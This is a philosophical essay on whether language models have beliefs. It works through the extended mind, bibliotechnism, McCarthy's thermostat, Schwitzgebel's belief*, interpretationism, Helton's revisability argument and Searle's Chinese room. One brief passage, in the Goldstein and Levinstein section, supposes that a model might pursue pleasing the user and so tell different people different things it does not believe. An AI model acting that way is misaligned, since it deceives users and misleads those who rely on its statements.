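People also write sentences for themselves. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, describe a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, finds the address, 53rd Street, in his notebook and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Inga plainly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called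 it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto only believed that the notebook contained the address. They argue that it adds a pointless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto from the skin in but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Burge's two Arts also differed in belief without differing inside, but they behaved in the same way. Otto and his twin end up on different streets because their notebooks contain different addresses.

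A person doesn't believe everything in every book they own. Otto's notebook is different because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically trusts what he finds. The entry is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that past endorsement is necessary, since perhaps people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. They think the Internet would fail several of these conditions for most people, but certain files on someone's own computer might meet them.

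Clark and Chalmers answer several objections. One is that Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and someone might steal it. They reply that Inga loses access to her memory when she is drunk, and that a surgeon could tamper with it. Another objection is that Otto has to look at a page, while Inga simply remembers. They don't see why the experience of retrieving information should determine whether it is a belief.

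The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that ink marks have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning without anyone's agreement. It is unclear how strong this objection is, because people sometimes remember a name by picturing how it looks on paper, and that picture depends on the same conventions as the ink.

Daniel Weiskopf's objection, that notebook entries don't update together as beliefs do, is more troublesome. If Inga learns that the museum has moved to Queens, she will also stop expecting to have lunch at the café across the road from it. When Otto crosses out "53rd Street", his entry about the café doesn't change. This gives someone who accepts holism about belief a reason to deny that the entry is a belief. But people's memories also contain out-of-date entries, and Otto would probably correct the café entry once he had read both pages.

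A stricter critic might count only conscious thoughts as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers concede that this may be the most consistent way to exclude Otto's notebook entry, but it would also exclude most of what Inga believes at any moment.

### A notebook for a language model

Developers often attach a store of text to a language model. When a user asks a question, software searches the store for relevant passages and adds them to the context window. If it does this before every answer, the store is as constantly present as Otto's notebook, and access is easy as long as the search works. Automatic trust is more doubtful, because the network will often base its answer on a passage from the store but may also contradict it.

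The condition of past endorsement is even harder to meet, because people wrote most of what is in these stores. Some assistants also save their own notes for later conversations, and these are more like the entries in Otto's notebook. But saving a note counts as endorsing it only if the model can endorse things, which is still in question.

Otto's case can't help much with this, because Otto is already a believer. He wants to see the exhibition, and he would have plenty of beliefs without the notebook. Clark and Chalmers are extending a mind, not making one. Suppose, though, that a woman puts all her appointments into an assistant's store, never makes plans without asking it and never doubts the answer. By their conditions, the entries look like *her* beliefs, and the network is just her way of finding the page. (Clark and Chalmers allow that even a spouse or a favourite waiter might store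 some of a person's beliefs.)

The general principle in "The Extended Mind" is that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever the information is. So perhaps a network and its store could together hold a belief. But Otto's notebook entry guides what he does because he wants to get somewhere. Someone who ascribes a belief to the network and its store should also be able to point to something that plays the role of that desire.

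### Libraries and librarians

A library contains far more sentences than Otto's notebook, but it does not believe any of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are *cultural technologies*, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already thought. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a version of this view that they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from the meaning of human texts.

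Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view is consistent with language models producing many sentences that nobody has written before. They start with a page about Shakespeare that flies into a faulty photocopier. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant to copy the page, because the right sort of causal chain connects the word to one that an author wrote. They call such meaning *derivative*.

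Suppose a program picks single words at random from a pile of books and by chance prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word has a suitable history, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence blown into sand by the wind. A better program takes the sentence about Shakespeare and swaps in another name, printing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it means something because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

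Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve *intelligibility*. A text is intelligible, roughly, if someone could understand it by the conventions of its language. A model trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit the meanings of its words from the training texts, along with whatever makes those words combine into a meaningful sentence.

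New names are harder to explain as inheriting their reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training texts had used the name for Robespierre, so there was no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald think a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts would be an even clearer case, since the things named didn't exist before.

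Perhaps the reference comes from human intentions at another stage. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's answers during training, but they expect that models without that training could do the task well enough. They also consider the developers, who might intend all the model's output to mean something, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful names. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random process could have generated the same request with no user involved.

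The remaining option is the reader, which they think is the most promising one for bibliotechnism. But an account that relies on readers has to avoid counting too many things as meaningful. They imagine a frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog hasn't used a word.

On a standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If a language model has intentions, the same theory explains how a name it introduces, such as "Marion Starlight", can refer. There may be other explanations. People often introduce names in writing, as in "Let ABC be a triangle", and a model might pass on this practice just as it passes on intelligibility. Lederman and Mahowald are also somewhat sympathetic to denying that the new names mean anything.

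Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names provide some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may say that Lu holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by studying its weights, and interpretationists would count that in favour of the belief. Lederman and Mahowald stress that none of this requires consciousness, which they doubt models have, and that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs too. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept everything they report about models and still think that a model is an unusual kind of library rather than something with beliefs.

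### Copying the weights

Language models also differ from librarians in that anyone with the file of a model's weights can duplicate the model exactly. If we run the duplicate on a second computer with the same software, it will assign the same probabilities to the next token, apart from small rounding differences. We can't duplicate Priya's brain this way. This difference might suggest that whatever a model holds is more like the text of a book than like a state of mind.

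Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often contrasted two ways of passing on what a network has learned. Identical copies of a network can each train on different data and then pool the changes to their weights, so every copy learns from all the data. This works because each weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains match connection by connection, so Tom couldn't use Priya's connection strengths even if he had a complete list of them. She has to teach him through her outputs, such as text messages, and his brain has to adjust its own connections.

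Networks can also learn from each other through *distillation*, in which a "student" network trains to match the outputs of a "teacher". Hinton and two colleagues found in 2015 that the student can learn a lot from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher may give "Sydney" a small probability and "teapot" almost none, so the student can learn which mistakes are more reasonable. The student can come to give much the same answers as the teacher with quite different weights. In that respect it is more like Tom, who had to rebuild Priya's meaning from two words, than like a duplicate of the teacher.

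Copying the weights avoids this rebuilding, but it doesn't follow that weights are only a kind of text. The file on a disk is like a text in some ways, since it is a long string of numbers that we can post to someone. Once a computer runs it, though, the second machine has the first one's dispositions as well. It will tend to give the same answers, make the same mistakes and respond to corrections in the same way. If any of those dispositions amounted to a belief in the first machine, the second has its own instance of it. (Whether the two machines would count as one believer is another matter.)

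Brains are hard to copy because of how they happen to be built. If surgeons could duplicate Priya's brain connection by connection, the duplicate would presumably also expect to find the parliament in Canberra, but we wouldn't conclude that Priya had never believed it was there.

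## Theories on which a belief is a state, and what each says of machines

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, credited a thermostat with three beliefs, although nobody has suggested that a thermostat thinks in an inner code. He was partly trying to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk of machines having beliefs, but he also thought that engineers would need such talk.

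### McCarthy's thermostat

If we have a program's complete listing, we can in principle work out everything it will do by simulating it and its surroundings, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy pointed out that this is often no help, because we usually can't observe exactly what state the program is in, and the simulation might be a billion times too slow. One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If it won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota, or that he has only just had a turn. Someone who knows little about the system's inner workings can often find the fault by testing these guesses.

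McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

He doubted that anyone could write down a single definition of belief, in terms of a machine's states, that would work for every machine. He proposed judging a whole scheme of ascriptions at once. Let $B(s, p)$ mean that the machine believes the sentence $p$ when it is in state $s$. We choose the language of these sentences for our own convenience, so the machine needn't contain them. (McCarthy wrote as if sentences were the things believed, but said that he had come to prefer propositions.) A scheme is better the more fully it meets these conditions:

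- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They change in reasonable ways and not too quickly, for example through observation, inference or incoming messages.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, they are among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
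- Where necessary, the scheme includes beliefs about the machine itself, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
- The scheme ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does.

McCarthy stated the last condition more exactly. Suppose that everything scheme $B_1$ ascribes, scheme $B_2$ ascribes too, but not the other way round:

$$\forall s\, \forall p\, \big(B_1(s,p) \rightarrow B_2(s,p)\big)$$

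If $B_1$ accounts for the same outputs and changes of state, we should prefer it, which is why we don't ascribe beliefs to stones. If several schemes are reasonably good, the machine believes only what all of them ascribe to it. McCarthy didn't expect these schemes to differ much, just as people almost never find two sensible solutions to a coded message unless it is very short.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat a belief for each of these three states, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no belief about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It doesn't understand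 the concept of being too cold either, because the words belong to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he found it useful to do so when the upstairs of his own house got too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

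In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He held that a theory that implies otherwise is false and leaves out what made the word "belief" interesting. Real beliefs, he argued, can be firm, hesitant, anxious or superstitious, and a thermostat can't have beliefs like that.

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities to machines one at a time, because the machines of his day had so few of them. He declined to discuss objections that a machine must also do X before it can have any. On his view, then, a thermostat could have a belief without ever hesitating. He included the thermostat because such a simple case makes clear what we are doing when we ascribe a belief.

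I think Searle is right about the thermostat, even by McCarthy's own standard. If Priya believes that the room is too cold, she may put on a jumper, shut the window, complain to Tom or go and sit in the kitchen. The thermostat only sends a signal to the furnace, so we learn far less by ascribing this belief to the thermostat than to Priya. McCarthy's conditions help us choose between ways of ascribing beliefs, but they don't settle whether to ascribe beliefs at all when the wiring explains everything. A language model is a harder case on both counts, because it can produce a great variety of suitable sentences about a cold room and nobody can predict them by reading its weights.

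### Dispositionalism and two objections

Priya's jumper and her complaints suggest another theory of belief, *dispositionalism*. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, to believe that the room is too cold is to be disposed to act and react as if it were. On this view, no particular item in Priya's head has to be the belief, and she can believe things while she is asleep.

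Critics usually raise two objections. The first is that what people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Priya won't put on a jumper if she likes being cold, or if she believes that her only jumper is in the wash. So we can't say which behaviour goes with the belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires, and then we haven't explained the mind in terms of behaviour alone.

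The other is that people can believe something without acting on it, or act as if they believe something they don't. A paralysed man may believe that the room is too cold and be unable to do anything about it. A spy may take care never to act on what she knows. An actor can shiver and reach for a jumper in a theatre that he finds too warm.

Dispositionalists can answer much of this by counting more than outward behaviour. The paralysed man is still disposed to feel cold and to conclude that the window must be open, and the spy would act differently if she thought nobody was watching. But if the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to feel, a machine without feelings lacks some of them.

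### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has defended this broader kind of dispositionalism for more than twenty years. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (Schwitzgebel 2026) presents it as a form of *superficialism*, the view that whether something has a belief depends only on readily observed facts about it, not on deeper ones.

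Superficialists can disagree about what counts as the surface. Someone might hold that a robot is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Someone else might include a cat's internal organs in the surface but leave out its DNA. In the case of belief, behaviourists include only how a thing acts or would act. They would have to accept that an object made of solid balsa wood believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, if it would always act exactly like a person who believes this. (Schwitzgebel doubts that there could be such an object.)

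Schwitzgebel holds that a belief includes dispositions to feel and infer, as well as to act. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted when she sees a pair, and to infer that a friend who buys one has poor taste. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, since she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel also counts as part of the belief her disposition to wear the dungarees if she wants to put off a suitor.

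Inferring is itself a mental act, so this may look like the circularity that critics complain about. Schwitzgebel answers with a technique from David Lewis, which describes the whole network of mental states at once by how they connect with each other, with behaviour and with experience. Each mental term then only marks a place in the network, and in principle we could do without it.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. Some brain structure produces these dispositions in humans, but a creature with a different structure and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

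Schwitzgebel defends superficialism first by appealing to intuition. He imagines an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils in horror, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would naturally say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with insides just like ours, but with no tendency to avoid or criticise dungarees, wouldn't seem to believe this.

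Schwitzgebel also says that we care what people believe because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer. Suppose we used "belief" only for creatures with our inner architecture, and "schmelief" for creatures that act, feel and infer as we do but have a different architecture. We would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, since that is what matters when, for example, we buy somebody a birthday present. We would also use that word for new acquaintances whose insides we hadn't examined. Schwitzgebel suggests that "belief" has always meant this, or should have.

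In his third defence, Schwitzgebel replies to Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argued in 2018 that a scientific account of belief must describe the underlying cognitive architecture. On their view, beliefs are relations to structured inner representations, and psychologists should find out what beliefs are by studying how people acquire, store and change them. Schwitzgebel does not object to this research, but he thinks it produces a science of human or mammalian belief. If we define belief by its findings, we may rule out aliens and machines merely because they are built differently. He adds that personality psychologists also do not describe the underlying architecture, and nobody calls them unscientific.

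This seems right as a point about definitions, but it leaves Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's work on inner structure more relevant than it may appear. We can observe only a few of the situations in which a disposition might show. With people, we fill in the rest by assuming that they work roughly as we do. We can't assume this about a language model, so a superficialist who wants to know what it would do in new situations has a good reason to examine its inner structure, as evidence of the belief rather than as part of it.

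### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that a being with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline case of a believer, because it would lack a large part of what we care about. He says that most scientists and members of the public think no machine is yet conscious in any meaningful sense, but that this agreement might soon break down and, if it does, probably won't return for a long time. We may then be unable to tell whether machines have beliefs in the full sense.

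People will still want to talk about what machines are likely to do. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces the term *belief\**, pronounced with or without the asterisk, for a state that has the behavioural side of belief and carries no commitment to experience. Schwitzgebel would say that a language model believes\* a claim if, roughly:

- It consistently outputs the claim, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about it directly.
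- It often does so when the claim is relevant to another question.
- It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it or denies anything that plainly follows from it.
- It commonly draws plain conclusions from the claim together with its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is about to output.
- All this stays fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, it answered iron, counted along the row, and ended with cobalt. Cobalt is correct, but Schwitzgebel wouldn't say that the model believed\* it. ChatGPT 4.5 likewise changed its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. But he found that models were very stable about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and used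 it well in inferences. That is probably enough for belief\*. Newer models make fewer mistakes like Claude's, but that only moves the boundary between their beliefs\* and their guesses. Schwitzgebel doesn't think any precise rule will locate that boundary. He recommends asking whether ascribing a belief\* is good enough for the purpose at hand.

Suppose a nursing robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody has since moved them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks who moved them. We would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will talk this way until it stops seeming like an analogy, and that the question of whether robots *really* believe will seem like a philosopher's quibble. The word "belief" will have changed its meaning, and we will need another word to ask about consciousness.

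A machine may thus have some of the properties of a believer without the rest. This is a fairly common view. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) points out that even philosophers who warn against taking machine beliefs for granted tend to treat belief as a cluster of separable properties, each of which can come in degrees.

### What ordinary speakers say

Schwitzgebel relies on what we would find it natural to say, which psychologists and philosophers can study by asking people. Suppose most people in a survey said that a robot with a computer processor for a brain believes that two and two make four, but that it cannot feel pain.

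Those answers would count against Schwitzgebel's claim that full belief requires conscious experience, at least as a claim about the ordinary concept. But when people say that the robot "believes" a sum, they might be speaking loosely, as they do when they say that a phone thinks it is in Melbourne. An arithmetical belief also involves hardly any feeling, so it is a poor test of whether feelings matter to believing that dungarees are hideous.

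Philosophers also discuss *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically like us but have no conscious experience. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about whether zombies have beliefs, and refers to a 2021 paper on intuitions about zombies by Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma. Most people will know the word "zombie" from films, where zombies don't seem to think much, so it would be safer to describe the creature without naming it when asking people whether it has beliefs.

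A careful survey would be decent evidence of how people now use the word "belief", and so of whether it is a misuse of English to say that a robot believes something. We can't learn from it whether the robot has the dispositions of a believer, let alone experiences, because the respondents aren't in a position to know. A chatbot's name and friendly manner might also sway their answers.

### Beliefs that exist but aren't quite real

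The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks our ordinary concept of belief is less superficial than Schwitzgebel supposes. When people explain Priya's actions by her beliefs, they seem to mean that something stored inside her caused her to act. If science finds no such things, or finds that they don't form a natural kind, the concept is misleading and we should revise it.

*Irrealizm a nastawienia sądzeniowe* (Posłajko 2016) leaves room for a moderate anti-realism on which reports of people's beliefs can still be true, even though beliefs don't cause anything or don't form a natural kind. Posłajko now calls his position minimal non-realism and answers its critics in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. The main idea, as Zawidzki explains it in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, is that a category can exist without being real. An example is the category of objects within a mile of Canberra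 that weigh less than a teapot. It exists, but it is arbitrary, and no scientist would consider it, unlike gold, a real division of nature.

Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept of belief contains both tendencies. People sometimes treat beliefs as stored causes, but when they consider creatures with different internal structures, they judge by how those creatures act and react. In his view, saying that Priya put on a jumper "because" she believed the room was cold doesn't show that her belief is a stored cause. We also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility isn't a separate item inside the glass.

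Posłajko holds that no hidden fact about belief could prevent us from extending the word to machines if we find it useful. Schwitzgebel thinks Posłajko should therefore welcome belief\*, although Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) mentions artificial systems only in passing. But even if how we use the word is partly up to us, some choices would mislead people. Someone who hears that a chatbot believes her story may infer that it will remember the story next week, or that it would be hurt to find out she had lied.

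### Interpretationism in Dennett and Davidson

*Interpretationists* hold that a thing has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can rely on how the thing is designed to work, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. If this works reliably and nothing simpler does as well, Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether the thing really has beliefs.

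This is why Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs to a chess program. McCarthy agreed with his reasons but thought he ascribed too many, because the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions and almost none about chess in general. No program could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and White may be able to cramp Black's position by attacking it. McCarthy also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. A program can repeatedly infer "Y" from "X" and "If X, Y" without having any belief about that form of inference.

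Donald Davidson started from the problem of how an interpreter could understand people whose language she doesn't know. Suppose a man looks out at the rain and says something. She can guess what his words mean if she assumes he believes it is raining, and she can guess what he believes if she knows what his words mean, but at first she knows neither. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which requires her to assume that the man is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent, and then to find the meanings and beliefs that fit together best. On Davidson's view, someone whose words and actions can't fit any such pattern has no beliefs.

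This interpreter can get plenty of sentences from a language model, but she can't watch it look out at the rain and see whether it reaches for an umbrella. She could assume that its words mean what they mean in English. This works well in practice, but it skips the part of Davidson's procedure that connects a speaker's words with the speaker's surroundings.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Dennett for a more relaxed approach. They discuss a claim by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan that when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. Their reply is that the network's internal processing is much richer than this suggests. They also observe that we can't see other people's mental states any more than a model's. We ascribe them because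 it saves us from having to deal with the complicated machinery underneath. So they suggest asking when it is reasonable to do the same with language models, not whether the models have the "real" thing.

Someone like Searle would say that interpretationism avoids the question. A weather forecaster may say for convenience that a storm wants to reach the coast, even though storms want nothing. Interpretationists can answer that the forecaster has a better way to predict storms, and that a storm doesn't find clever ways around obstacles. How well this answer works for language models depends on how much of their behaviour we could predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

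### Goldstein and Levinstein on action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that, on several philosophical theories of representation, language models have internal states that represent the world. But for interpretationists, a system can have beliefs only if it also has desires, and vice versa. Roughly, its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. So even a model full of accurate representations would have no beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised to promote any goal.

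Goldstein and Levinstein consider it a weak objection that a language model only produces text and so can't act. Engineers have connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick out a bag of potato chips from other things on a counter and fetch it. Goldstein and Levinstein also see no reason why a person whose whole life took place in text messages couldn't have beliefs and desires.

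One of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples comes from experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. An older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the first player if it had already played the second. GPT-4's offers didn't change in this way, but it accepted smaller offers as the second player if it had already played the first. They take such results to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. I find this fairly weak evidence, because almost any earlier text can affect a model's output, and having played the other role doesn't change which offer will pay best.

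Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as editors and web browsers, are a better example. They can break a large task into parts, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's request, believes that the fault is in a certain file, and intends to fix it next.

Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations. The user sets the agent's goal, so the desire we ascribe to it depends on someone else's instructions. One could say the same of many employees, although they usually also have goals of their own, such as getting paid. Agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs as people do, although this is less true of assistants that save notes. Raphaël Millière has also argued that the training that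 makes models helpful and harmless gives them only shallow tendencies that depend on how a prompt is worded. If an agent's behaviour results from a mix of training, developers' instructions and users' requests, it may not have a single set of goals from which we could work out what it believes.

They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see all its outputs as serving one goal. They suggest two answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a sonnet. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it isn't saying what it believes.

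I doubt that an interpretationist can make much use of the second suggestion. We can recognise a human liar because her other behaviour contradicts what she says, as when she says that the ice is safe but walks round the lake. If a model only prints sentences, and they don't express its beliefs, there is hardly any other behaviour to interpret. An agent that edits files is easier to interpret, since it might say that the code works and then go back to fix it. Treating each conversation as a separate agent fits the evidence better. But the beliefs would have to be stable at least within the conversation, and a user who asked what "ChatGPT" believes would be asking about something that doesn't exist.

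Representationalists have an easier task, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, because researchers can examine everything inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. An internal state that represents Canberra as the capital still has to play the right role to count as a belief, and it is hard to say that it plays that role if it doesn't guide what the model does from one prompt to the next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose roughly four criteria for such a state: accuracy (the representations should tend to be correct), coherence (they should fit together logically), uniformity (the model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects) and use (the model should use the representations to produce its output). No criterion is enough by itself. For example, a representation can be accurate but make no difference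 to what the model prints, like Stich's screen, which surgeons could remove without the patient noticing.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still unclear whether models have robust dispositions to act. They recommend testing how far a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes. This seems sensible, but the results may well vary by model and by topic, in which case the answer about belief would vary too.

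### Must a believer be able to change its mind?

Suppose that Priya hears that Australia has moved its capital to Hobart. If she reads the new law, watches the parliament open there and still expects to find it in Canberra, something has gone wrong. The philosopher Grace Helton has used this thought to argue that believers must be able to revise their beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein set it out, her argument has two premises:

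1. You believe something only if you are obliged to change that belief when you get strong evidence against it.
2. You are obliged to do something only if you are able to do it.

On one such theory, you believe something only if you can revise it in response to strong evidence. A critic of machine belief could add that a language model's weights don't change after training. The critic would conclude that what the model learned about Canberra was never a belief, because no evidence from a user can change it.

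Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn within a conversation. If a user tells a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks for Marie Curie's, the model will often do better than it would without those examples. One study found that GPT-2's answers improved with more examples much as an ideal statistical reasoner's would. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

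They also distinguish *dispositional* beliefs, which someone holds even when not thinking about them, from *occurrent* beliefs, which are currently active. In a language model, the weights would store the dispositional representations and the activations would carry the occurrent ones. Only the activations respond to evidence from a user. So even if Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs without any dispositional ones. That would make it a strange believer, since most of Priya's beliefs are dispositional at any given time.

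The reply also depends on what makes the activations change. A user can get the model to write about Hobart by pasting in a report of the new law or by asking for a story set in a Hobart parliament, but only the report is evidence. Helton's argument requires an ability to respond to evidence *as* evidence. A model shows this ability only if it treats the two cases differently, for example by going back to Canberra as the capital when the story ends but not when the user stops discussing the report. Examples that improve the model's guesses about nationalities don't test this ability.

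Helton's first premise is also open to doubt. Some people with delusions seem unable to give them up whatever the evidence, yet we ordinarily say that they believe them. A defender can reply that these people still have the ability but something blocks it, or that a delusion isn't really a belief. It would be awkward, though, to give the first reply for every stubborn human and refuse to consider it for machines. Developers can change a model's weights by training it further on new evidence, so in a sense even its stored information can respond to evidence. But the developers make that change, so it is doubtful that the model itself has the ability.

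### Norms of belief

Another argument is based on a norm, which many philosophers accept, that one should believe something only if it is true. If Priya believes that it is raining and it isn't, her belief is incorrect, whereas a guess would have been unlucky, but there needn't have been anything wrong with making it.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs if either of two main views about the norms of belief is right. On the first, which she calls mere constitutivism, belief has a norm, but the norm is trivial or purely conceptual. Perhaps it is part of the concept of belief that a belief is correct if true, just as it is part of the concept of a chess bishop that it moves diagonally, and nobody is under any further obligation. On the second, *normativism*, believers really ought to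 comply with the norm. Her argument doesn't apply to a third main view, that belief has no norms. She also argues that language models have no intentions if either of the first two views is right.

If this argument works, its conclusion is strong, because it doesn't depend on how well a model performs. A model could answer every question about Australia correctly and still not believe anything. One reason to think so is that a network trained to predict text meets its training standard when it continues a quiz sheet full of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

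Herrmann and Levinstein reply to one version of this reasoning that a system may keep track of what is true as a means to its goal, even if truth isn't the goal. Later training has also shaped most models by standards other than prediction.

This shows that a model could conform to a norm of truth, but normativists may also require a believer to be able to recognise that it ought to get things right. A good clock conforms to the norm of showing the right time, yet it is not to blame when it is wrong. *Chatting with Bots* discusses a similar requirement for assertion, that whoever asserts something must understand the norms of asserting. It answers that chatbots largely behave as those norms require, so they plausibly encode them at least implicitly, and that implicit understanding may be enough. Something similar may be true of belief, since a two-year-old who looks for her ball under the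 sofa seems to believe that it is there, though she has probably never considered whether she ought to believe only what is true.

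## Thought experiments about using symbols without understanding them

John Searle's 1980 paper, which denied that thermostats have beliefs, is better known for a story about a locked room. Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Some researchers held that a machine running such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI".

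### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He also has rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand out when others come in, and these identify the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the symbols they send in "stories" and "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

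The same people also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them. To an outsider, his answers in both languages look equally good. But when an English story is about a hamburger, he knows that, while he has no idea what the Chinese stories are about.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
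2. The man in the room runs the program, since he does everything with the symbols that a computer would do.
3. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so Searle draws the same conclusion about every program. He argues that programs work only with the shapes of symbols, or *syntax*, which is never enough to produce meaning, or *semantics*. He says that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content and has no particular shape, because different languages can express it in indefinitely many ways. Fodor could agree, since his inner sentences are also supposed to have content, but he would then have to explain where they get it.

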